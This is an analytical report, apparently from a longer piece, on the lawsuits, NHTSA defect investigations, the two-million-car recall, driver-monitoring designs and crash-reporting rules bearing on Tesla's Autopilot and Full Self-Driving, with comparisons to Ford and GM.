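The DMV also had less to prove than most private plaintiffs. Unlike the bystanders in the Miami case, whose misrepresentation claim failed, it could base its case on the wording of Tesla's statements without showing that a particular victim had relied on them.

### Buyers who paid for self-driving

In early 2017 Thomas LoSavio bought driver-assistance software for his new Model S, paying $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, which includes features such as automated parking, and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving. He sued in 2022, as did several other buyers, and Lin's court combined their cases. LoSavio says he was misled by the claim that the car already had all the hardware it needed for full self-driving, and by Musk's promise that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. Tesla doesn't dispute that its cars still can't make that trip on their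 own.

On a 2024 earnings call, Musk came close to an admission about the hardware when he told investors that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving with third-generation hardware. He called this "painful and difficult" and said he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

Tesla again argued that it had told buyers the truth, saying its manuals and contracts had made it "crystal clear" that the technology was there to assist the driver. Lin answered that those documents described what the car could do at the time. A buyer could believe all of them and still expect the same hardware to drive the car one day. Tesla's defence therefore works better against a driver who thought the car could already drive itself than against a customer who paid for a future product.

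One of Tesla's disclaimers may have made things worse. On the same web page as the hardware claim, Tesla said that self-driving would depend on software validation and regulatory approval. The buyers presented evidence that Tesla had never applied for approval to deploy a Level 3 or higher car in California. If so, customers who read the disclaimer might have blamed regulators for a technical delay and waited longer to sue.

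In August 2025 Lin certified the case as a class action, which allows one buyer to sue on behalf of many. She limited the class to Californians who had paid for Full Self-Driving and had not agreed to private arbitration, which Tesla's purchase agreements have required since May 2017 unless the buyer opts out.

The parties mainly disputed whether the buyers had all seen the hardware claim. Lin reasoned that Tesla doesn't advertise in the usual way and that its Autopilot web page was the main source of detail about the software, so almost everyone about to spend thousands of dollars would have read that page. Tesla produced traffic figures showing that in December 2019 more than 11 million people visited its website but only about 14,000 visited the Autopilot page. Lin thought this proved little, because most visitors to the site weren't buying Full Self-Driving. However, she refused to certify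 a class over the cross-country promise, because Musk had made it only four times and one of his tweets about it drew about 300 engagements.

On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the class certification. The judges held that the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Buyers could complete a purchase without opening the Autopilot page (Ehsan, *Tesla Just Won in Court*, 2026). The court didn't decide whether the hardware claim was true, and the case continues before Lin.

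Losing class status matters because each buyer's claim is too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5,000 buyers each paid $8,000 for the software. As a class, they would have a claim for $40 million. Few would sue alone, because each would have to spend more on lawyers than the software cost. If one in a hundred did, the company would face claims totaling $400,000.

The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts, but under its reasoning it is easier to prove that customers saw a company's warnings than its promises. Every Tesla driver received a warning, because a message appears each time the driver switches on the steering function. Buyers can't show that they all saw the promises, which Tesla and Musk made on an optional web page, on Twitter and at press conferences. Customers will find it hard to sue as a group when a company puts its warnings where everyone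 must see them and its boldest claims where customers have to look for them. Tesla buyers could still try to certify a smaller class of people who can prove they saw the web page.

Shareholders don't face the same obstacle. In securities cases, US courts can presume that investors relied on a false public statement, because it affects the share price they all pay. A claim in a tweet or on an earnings call may therefore expose a company to more liability to its investors than to its customers. Tesla has faced lawsuits from both groups, including the Texas shareholders' suit that followed the Miami verdict. The risk of investor lawsuits evidently did not stop Tesla from repeating its original hardware claim on an earnings call in May 2017, so that risk may not explain why Musk was later so frank about the hardware on another call.

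### How Tesla's wording changed

| Date | Legal pressure | Tesla's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Consumer groups complain to the FTC | Keeps both names |
| May 2021 to July 2022 | The DMV investigates and files its accusation | Keeps both names |
| September 2022 | Buyers sue | Keeps both names |
| November 2023 | The DMV files further accusations | Later replaces "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" |
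| May and June 2024 | Judges let the buyers' hardware claim and the DMV's case go ahead | Removes the hardware claim from its website in August 2024 |
| December 2025 | The DMV sets a 60-day deadline | Discontinues Autopilot in January 2026 and drops the name in California |

Complaints alone seem to have achieved little. Tesla changed its wording after the cases against it had become harder to dismiss, and it dropped "Autopilot" only when it faced a suspension with a set date. The timing alone doesn't establish the cause, since federal regulators were pressing Tesla during the same period. NHTSA had criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control, and had pointed out that other carmakers generally use more conservative terms such as "assist". California is the clearest case of cause and effect, because Tesla acted by the deadline while insisting in court that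 it had done nothing wrong.

The buyers' lawsuit also suggests that legal risk shaped Tesla's wording. In May 2024 Lin let the claim about the hardware statement proceed but dismissed a claim based on the 2016 video. She reasoned that the car in the video was driving itself, however badly, and that Tesla had not promised full autonomy by any particular date. Three months later Tesla removed the hardware statement, but the video, with its line about "legal reasons", was still on the website in August 2025. Removing the statement also limited Tesla's legal exposure, since Lin ended the class period when it was removed. Tesla may instead have removed it simply because it realised that the older computers weren't good enough.

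The new name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)," improves disclosure because every buyer sees the most important limitation, even those who never open the manual. The name is still odd because "Supervised" contradicts much of what "Full Self-Driving" implies.

There is less evidence that these cases changed the cars. Tesla went further than the DMV required by discontinuing Autopilot, since the agency had objected to the name, not the software. But the company may have had commercial reasons to retire its more basic system. By the second quarter of 2026, it had 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, according to Ehsan. The DMV's order did not require better driver monitoring or a geofence, so Tesla could comply without changing how its cars respond to a driver who looks away.

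## Recalls, defect investigations and the design of driver monitoring

Federal defect investigations changed Tesla's cars more than California's order about the name "Autopilot" did. The largest led to a recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023. Tesla had won both of its Autopilot trials to that point, and the Miami verdict was still 20 months away. General Motors and Ford had already built systems that watch the driver with a camera, without facing a comparable investigation or verdict.

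### How a car checks its driver

The simplest method measures torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. People who hold a wheel constantly nudge it slightly, so the car treats small forces as a sign that the driver is holding it. A driver with a light grip may get a warning while watching the road carefully, and a driver with one hand on the wheel can pass this check while looking at a phone, as Walter Huang probably did for much of the last minute before his fatal crash.

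A camera aimed at the driver's face gets closer to measuring attention. GM launched Super Cruise on a Cadillac in 2017 with a camera that tracks the driver's head. Ford's BlueCruise tracks both head position and gaze. According to the NTSB, if the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, BlueCruise shows a message and usually sounds a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, it adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines. At 70 mph, a car travels about 510 feet before the first warning.

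According to NBC Connecticut, Teslas have torque sensors in the steering wheel, and newer ones have a cabin camera that tracks the driver's gaze. Drivers who ignore warnings also face lockouts, but these achieve little if they can end them as easily as George McGee did.

Geofencing limits where a system runs, whatever the driver is doing. GM's Super Cruise works only on roads that GM has mapped. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on "Blue Zones", limited-access highways that Ford has mapped in detail, and only up to 80 mph. It also has a hands-on mode, which works at up to 113 mph on any type of road with clear lane markings. Ford's geofence therefore limits only where drivers may let go of the wheel, and the car can still steer itself on other roads. The Miami plaintiffs wanted a stricter limit from Tesla, one that would have switched off the steering function altogether on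 Card Sound Road.

### What Ford's camera missed

Ford's system is stricter than the one Tesla had in 2019, but two crashes in early 2024 exposed gaps in it. In the San Antonio crash, the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The car gave him two warnings in that time, the second eight seconds before impact. During the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, never for longer than 0.4 seconds. A glance of 0.2 seconds is enough to restart the system's five-second timer, so each of his glances restarted it, and the system rated him as attentive.

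None of his glances at the navigation screen in those five seconds lasted more than 1.6 seconds. That is within the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car screens, so a rule about single glances would not have caught him either. The NTSB pointed out that Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, already requires cars to add up repeated short glances to earn its top rating.

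Eight days later, a Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in a Philadelphia work zone and killed their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. She was probably using her phone, although the driver-monitoring camera recorded her as facing the windshield. NTSB investigators put a volunteer in the same seating position and found that the camera, which sits on the steering column, couldn't see a phone resting on top of the wheel.

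Both crashes happened on roads that Ford had approved for hands-free driving. A geofence keeps a system away from junctions and pedestrians, but it does not reduce the risk from a distracted driver on a motorway.

Ford also left an important limit out of the owner's manual. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford made this choice because radar and cameras can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The choice is defensible, but the manual included only the general warning that the cruise control is "not a crash warning or avoidance system". Ford explained the limit to investigators after three people had died. The car in San Antonio was doing 74.7 mph. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that could have reacted, but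 Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current versions to do so in such conditions. A driver who knew all this might supervise more closely at 75 mph than at 60.

The NTSB asked Ford to make its driver monitoring add up short glances away from the road and detect phones held in the driver's line of sight, but only in new vehicles. It also asked NHTSA to require all automakers to monitor drivers effectively.

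### From the Brown crash to a two-million-car recall

In May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer turned across his path. Neither he nor his Tesla Model S braked, and he died in the crash. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 after finding no trend that pointed to a safety defect. It noted that Tesla had since introduced "strikeout" lockouts, which disable Autopilot when a driver repeatedly ignores warnings.

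The NTSB took a harsher view eight months later. It recommended that Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. Tesla never answered, and the recommendations later helped the Miami plaintiffs win punitive damages. The six companies did not include GM and Ford, the two makers best known for geofencing.

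The NTSB also asked the Transportation Department and NHTSA to decide what data these systems should record. It rated their response unacceptable in 2020. NHTSA planned to begin work on a data-recording rule but dropped the plan in 2025, and the NTSB closed the recommendations as failures in 2026.

NHTSA opened another investigation into Autopilot on 13 August 2021, after Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles in eleven incidents. Ten months later it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. By then the investigation covered 830,000 cars and 16 crashes, with 15 injuries and one death, according to Fortune (2022).

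Investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489 because the data was insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't on, or the crash was unrelated to the alleged defect. Those 489 included 75 crashes involving the beta version of Full Self-Driving, one of them fatal. The other 467 fell into three groups, which NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes.

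| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering switched off Autopilot's steering but left the cruise control on | 111 | 0 |

Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the crashes with usable data on braking, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. One of the 13 fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, involved a tractor-trailer crossing a rural highway, much as Brown's crash had seven years earlier. NHTSA found that drivers in these crashes had been meeting Tesla's own requirements for engagement. If so, a driver could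 pass Tesla's checks without watching the road, and the problem wasn't just drivers ignoring them.

These figures show that Autopilot often failed to keep its drivers attentive, which was the alleged defect. They don't prove that Autopilot made crashes more common, because NHTSA had no reliable crash rate for comparison and inattentive people also hit visible objects in ordinary cars.

In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined "weak usage controls and high control authority". Control authority is how much of the driving the system takes over. Autopilot was easy to switch on and steered confidently, so drivers trusted it, but it did little to make sure they were still watching the road. After NHTSA asked other makers for information and tried their cars, it judged Tesla an "industry outlier".

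In the other makers' cars that NHTSA tested, a driver could steer a little and the system would pause, then resume by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's hand and, if the driver pushed harder, stopped steering. This design gave drivers a reason to leave the wheel alone. It also helps to explain the third group of crashes, because a driver could turn off the steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied closely, the crash came less than five seconds after the steering turned off.

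### A recall without agreement

NHTSA presented its tentative findings to Tesla in meetings from 16 October to 4 December 2023. On 5 December Tesla decided to recall all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation while "not concurring with the agency's analysis".

Tesla described the defect narrowly, writing that in some circumstances the "prominence and scope" of Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Before that, it explained at length that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". That was true of the statement about the controls, but Tesla had put on record its disagreement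 with the rest of the agency's analysis.

This resembles a settlement in which a company pays without admitting fault, and Tesla probably had similar reasons, since a defect report is public and a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it. But the recall required Tesla to name the cars, describe a defect and explain the fix, so the public learned more from this disagreement than from most of the lawsuits Tesla settled.

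The fix was a software update, which had reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the update's five parts and raises doubts about them.

| Problem | Tesla's change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that the steering has switched off | An optional setting in which steering by hand also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold, and drivers can change it while moving |
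| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed the sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers drift away from the task | A one-week suspension after three or five lockouts, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | Applies only after repeated lapses |
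| Warnings are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The suspension resembles one that the engineer Alan Moore proposed at the Miami trial. McGee would have reached even the five-lockout limit in about three weeks. Tesla could have written this rule years earlier, since it needed no new hardware and the cars were already logging lockouts.

Tesla did not add a geofence, although it repeated in the recall report that the steering function, except for a version for city streets, was meant for controlled-access highways.

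### Did the recall work?

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on the day it closed the original case. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five in which the driver had overridden the steering. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries from them. It is hard to tell from 20 crashes over a few months whether the update reduced the crash rate. Better evidence came from a test at NHTSA's research centre, where technicians covered the cabin camera and could find no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began.

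NHTSA also noticed that Tesla had sent out two other updates, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. The agency had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and it asked why the recall didn't include these fixes. This matters for disclosure because a recall requires a letter to owners, while an ordinary update may come with only a line or two in the release notes. A maker that can fix a hazard either way will usually prefer the less public one, even if it is eager to fix the hazard.

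Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor and frequent critic of the industry, said Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The opt-in setting and the covered-camera test support his view, but the one-week suspension does not, because losing Autopilot for a week gives drivers a real reason to behave differently.

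NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasoning, test results and internal documents. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla's first reply arrived on 1 July 2024 and has no public version because Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of it. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion since, so owners don't know whether the recall worked, though NHTSA's engineers may.

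### Poor visibility

Two more inquiries concern Full Self-Driving. One began in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Tesla had started to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, with software that was supposed to detect when visibility was too poor for them. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, having identified nine crashes, including the Arizona crash that killed Johna Story. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

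In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its view was impaired or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. This defeats the design of a Level 2 system, because a driver can make up for a blinded camera only by knowing that it is blinded, and glare or dust usually affects a person's view differently from a camera's. NHTSA suggested in a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that drivers may not have known that conditions had degraded the system or that they themselves had to act.

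Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on better detection of poor visibility the next day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Preparing the report may have made engineers look at the problem, or the same internal review may have led to both the report and the redesign. The redesign began after Tesla filed a report that regulation required, and months before the formal investigation. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

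Tesla was more optimistic in public, saying on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting had solved the problem with glare. More than a year later, NHTSA was still asking which cars had it.

The same July letter asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA thinks it bears on what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title alone proves nothing, and the contents aren't public. But plaintiffs' lawyers now know to ask for the document, so an investigation can help lawsuits even before the agency reaches a finding. NHTSA also told Tesla to supply each file's author, creation date and editing history. Nine months earlier, a Florida judge had found that Tesla stripped such details from documents in the Coral Gables case, although NHTSA didn't give that as its reason.

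### Red lights and wrong-way driving

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas that broke traffic laws with Full Self-Driving on, including by running red lights. The inquiry covers 2,882,566 cars, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency knew of 58 incidents at the start, some involving cars that drove in the wrong direction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). The count later rose to 80, made up of 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to EVMagz. Drivers therefore reported more than three-quarters of the incidents. Some of the first 58 happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the number of incidents may overstate how widespread the fault is.

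Tesla asked for more time to answer, telling NHTSA (2026) in January that a keyword search for traffic violations had returned thousands of irrelevant records and that 8,313 still had to be read by hand. It was also answering two other large requests from the agency. NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February. The burden was probably real, but it partly reflects how Tesla labels its data. A company that never sorts its records by type of failure will always need a lot of work to answer such questions.

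Investigations don't always lead to a recall. NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into Teslas that braked suddenly for no visible reason because it saw little danger to drivers. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

### Liability, regulation or competition?

People have credited liability with shaping Tesla's design since before Autopilot went on sale. In May 2015, press reports suggested that Tesla had solved its liability problem by making drivers trigger each automated lane change. The idea was that a driver who gives the command takes responsibility for what follows.

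Bryant Walker Smith's Robohub article *Why Tesla's purported liability 'fix' is technically and legally questionable* (2015) argued that a command from the driver doesn't clear the manufacturer, because fault is rarely all-or-nothing. He also expected many drivers to go for long stretches without changing lanes and to stop paying attention. Since that distraction was foreseeable, a victim could argue that Tesla should have designed against it, and could point to wheel sensors or eye tracking as safer designs already available. Smith had not asked Tesla for its reasons, and he acknowledged that the first news report might be incomplete.

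Later evidence supports Smith. All 13 fatal crashes in NHTSA's main groups were frontal collisions with something in the car's path. A lane-change command does not keep the driver alert in that situation. The Miami plaintiffs made nearly the argument he predicted, and the jury divided the fault. In a crash during a lane change, the driver's command might still help the maker by increasing the driver's share of the fault.

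The table sets each change beside the nearest earlier pressure, which is not always its cause.

| Date | Change | Nearest earlier lawsuit, investigation or market motive |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Tesla plans lane changes that the driver must trigger | Press reports cite liability |
| By January 2017 | Tesla adds lockouts for the rest of the trip | Brown's death and NHTSA's first inquiry |
| 2017 | GM launches Super Cruise with a driver-facing camera and a geofence | Selling hands-free driving |
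| May 2021 | Tesla starts using its cabin camera to check attention | The NTSB's 2020 criticism after Huang's death; rivals' cameras |
| By the 2022 model year | Ford sells BlueCruise with a camera and Blue Zones | Competition with Super Cruise |
| December 2023 | Tesla's recall adds suspensions and stricter checks | More than two years of investigation by NHTSA |
| By May 2024 | Tesla alters the sensitivity of one recall check, in a direction NHTSA did not state | None known |
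| June 2024 | Tesla starts work on better detection of poor visibility | Its report of a fatal crash to NHTSA the day before |
| December 2025 | Musk says an update to Full Self-Driving allows texting in some situations, a loosening | Demand for a less demanding product |

Regulation best explains Tesla's improvements to driver monitoring. Tesla introduced lockouts during one NHTSA inquiry and suspensions at the end of another, and in the second case it wrote that it was acting to resolve the investigation. Juries had given it little reason to act, since one blamed the driver and another found no manufacturing defect. Tesla improved monitoring while drivers were carrying nearly all the blame, which is evidence against the theory that liability drives safety spending. But Tesla still faced pressure from lawsuits. In November 2023, during its talks with NHTSA, a Florida trial judge allowed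 a claim for punitive damages over Jeremy Banner's death, and Huang's family was preparing for trial.

Competition better explains why GM and Ford used driver-facing cameras. Both wanted to sell hands-free driving, and a car can't use steering-wheel torque to check a driver whose hands are off the wheel, so they needed a camera. Safety ratings also give carmakers a commercial reason to improve driver monitoring, at least in Europe.

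Liability's effects are harder to see in a table like this because companies act partly out of fear of being sued. GM's lawyers may have insisted on the geofence years before anybody could sue over Super Cruise, and no court file would record it. Lawsuits and investigations also influence each other, as when the NTSB's unanswered letter contributed to the Miami case. The evidence that regulation changed Tesla's cars is therefore stronger than the evidence that liability did not.

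Competition can also weaken monitoring, since many owners dislike being nagged. Musk's remark about texting, which EVMagz reported in a headline, came about four months after the Miami verdict, while NHTSA had two open inquiries into the same software. He may have exaggerated what the update allowed. If he didn't, Tesla relaxed its checks despite the largest verdict in the field. That $243 million verdict comes to about $164 for each of the 1.48 million people subscribing to Full Self-Driving by mid-2026.

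## Crash reporting and who controls the data

NHTSA relies heavily on carmakers to report crashes involving driver assistance. Its Standing General Order has required these reports since 2021. But carmakers still control how much their cars record and can keep the most informative parts of each report from the public.

### What companies must report

NHTSA first served its crash-reporting order on 108 companies and required them to report some crashes within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list now has 106 companies, including suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia as well as carmakers.

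NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version in force, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if the crash was serious enough and the company's system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out crashes in which the system disengaged at the last moment, as Autopilot did just before the Key Largo crash.

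| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Other property damage | No report | Report the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

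The five-day reporting period starts when the company has notice of the crash, which can come from the car's signal, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts, so filing a report doesn't admit fault. That should make companies less afraid to report a crash than to write a recall notice, which has to describe a defect.

NHTSA amended the order on 24 April 2025. Earlier that year some observers had expected the new administration to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The amendment extended the reporting deadline from one day to five and stopped requiring Level 2 makers to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. It also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital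 car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version did little about underreporting.

NHTSA wants to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It intended to propose one in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In May 2026 the agency was still planning to propose the regulation, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) kept the order unchanged after public comments. The order runs until April 2028.

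One commenter asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. The agency refused because those reports had informed numerous investigations. It expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year, each taking about two hours of staff time, or fewer than four full-time jobs across the industry.

NHTSA also refused to require reports of near misses, because of the added burden. The order therefore wouldn't cover incidents like Walter Huang's earlier near misses at the barrier he later hit, which were probably the best warning of the crash that killed him.

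### Cars that phone home

A maker can report only the crashes it hears about. Some cars send data to the company within moments of an impact, while others send nothing, and the maker finds out only if the owner reports the crash and mentions that the driver-assistance system was on. On *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where it publishes the data, NHTSA warns that a maker with better-connected cars may report more crashes for that reason alone. The numbers below are invented.

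| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Crashes serious enough to report | 200 | 400 |
| Share the maker learns about | 95% | 20% |
| Reports sent to NHTSA | 190 | 80 |

Maker B's cars crash twice as often, yet Maker A files more than twice as many reports. If Maker B fitted its cars with Maker A's technology, its count would rise from 80 to 380 with no additional crashes. Its engineers might welcome the data, but the higher count would bring bad publicity.

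Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert's (2026) analysis for Electrek. That doesn't show that Teslas are more dangerous, because the share also depends on how many of its crashes each maker hears about. If Tesla heard about 95% of its crashes and the other makers about 20% of theirs, as in the invented example, Tesla's share of actual crashes would be about 54%. Lambert also thinks Tesla owners drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's customers.

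The order requires companies to report new information but not to look for it, which in theory should lead them to collect less. Tesla is evidence against that prediction, because it still collects far more than the order requires. Its data has other uses, such as improving the software and showing that a driver overrode the system, as in the crash into a house in Katy, Texas. Ford, whose crash notifications have gaps, may fit the prediction better.

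### Crash rates without miles

The order also doesn't require makers to report how many of their cars have the system or how far people drive with it on, so nobody can turn the counts into crash rates. Commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect mileage. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning tool and was not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It said it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

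Crash counts without crash rates are reasonable for finding defects. Eleven crashes into emergency vehicles were enough to start the investigation that led to Tesla's recall of two million cars. But buyers need rates to compare systems, and for those they have to rely on whatever the companies publish.

Tesla publishes its own figures, which compare the miles travelled per crash by its cars with driver assistance on and by American vehicles in general. The comparison makes the system look safer than it is, because people mostly use driver assistance on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

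Suppose that every car crashes once per 5 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, and that driver assistance makes no difference. If 90% of assisted miles are on motorways, assisted cars travel about 3.6 million miles per crash. If 30% of all other driving is on motorways, it averages about 1.3 million. Assisted driving then looks nearly three times as safe only because more of it happens on motorways.

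The age of the cars adds a second bias. The national average includes many old vehicles without automatic emergency braking, so part of Tesla's advantage comes from selling newer cars. A fairer test would compare the same cars on the same roads with the system on and off. Even that test would favor the system, because drivers tend to take over when the weather or traffic gets difficult.

Figures from a regulator can be wrong too. After Joshua Brown died using Autopilot in 2016, NHTSA reported that Tesla crash rates fell by about 40% after the cars got Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Whitfield, a sceptical researcher, asked for the data behind the claim. Wolfe reports in *Highway safety agency with dubious record in public information lawsuits* that NHTSA refused and Whitfield sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records.

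In September 2018, more than a year and a half after NHTSA published its finding, a federal judge rejected the agency's reasons for keeping the data secret. According to Salon (2019), Whitfield then reported that NHTSA had looked at only a limited part of the data, and that the full set pointed to a higher crash rate after Autosteer was installed.

Gaps in the data can easily reverse a result like this. If a fleet has 10 crashes in the 10 million miles before an update and 12 in the 10 million miles after it, its crash rate has risen by 20%. But if the records are missing 4 million of the earlier miles and none of the crashes, the rate seems to fall by 28%.

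Whitfield's result doesn't prove that Autosteer caused crashes either. Both he and NHTSA compared cars before and after they received the feature, and a car that has Autosteer isn't necessarily using it. His lawsuit did show that outsiders couldn't check a reassuring official figure until a court made the agency hand over the data.

### The blacked-out reports

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month as a spreadsheet. It lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. According to the order, the other fields contain the kind of information already available in police records. NHTSA tells companies to keep their claims narrow and to bracket the specific words they want to protect.

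Lambert found that Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. When a company claims that a narrative is confidential, NHTSA withholds it until the agency's chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid, so even an invalid claim can keep the text secret for years.

Other makers' openness is some evidence against the idea that companies reveal unflattering facts only when forced to, since they could have withheld the same information. But each of them has far fewer crashes to describe, and many of their narratives may contain little more than what a customer told a dealer.

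The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 to get the hidden fields. Tesla joined the case on the agency's side and argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. Tesla also said rivals could track how quickly it was improving and copy its internal processes. The newspaper answered that drivers can already see on their own screens which version they have, according to ArenaEV's *Tesla fights to keep crash info secret, cites competition, not just embarrassment*.

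Tesla's argument for keeping software versions confidential has some merit. An owner knows which version their own car is running, but a list of thousands of crashes sorted by version would show competitors which releases had performed badly. It would also show this to owners, who have more at stake.

In a ruling reported in April 2026, a federal judge in Washington held that the versions and narratives were confidential because releasing them would harm Tesla competitively. The judge also held that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the design-domain field would do harm (summarised in Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026)). In September, Lambert still listed that field among those Tesla blacks out.

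The design-domain field could embarrass Tesla because its manual limited the system to highways, but the software did not enforce that limit. If Tesla reported many crashes as outside the domain, it would admit that drivers often used the system where it wasn't meant to work. If it reported the same crashes as inside the domain, it would contradict its manual. Either answer would interest a plaintiff's lawyer, which gives Tesla a reason unrelated to competitors to hide the field.

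Redaction can also prevent lawsuits from starting. Lambert matches Tesla's reports to crashes using the details that remain public, such as the city, speed and time. He converts the time to the local zone and checks it against police accounts. Some of the fatal crashes he identified had appeared in the local news as ordinary accidents. A family that doesn't know Autopilot was on has little reason to sue Tesla, or to ask for the car's data before the car is scrapped.

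NHTSA's investigators can read the redacted material, so the redactions don't weaken recalls directly. But they leave the public dependent on the agency to notice a problem and act on it. Popa reported that the Dutch file on the approval of Tesla's system is also sealed.

### Reports that came months late

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla had complied with its crash-reporting order, according to *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. It sent many of these late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

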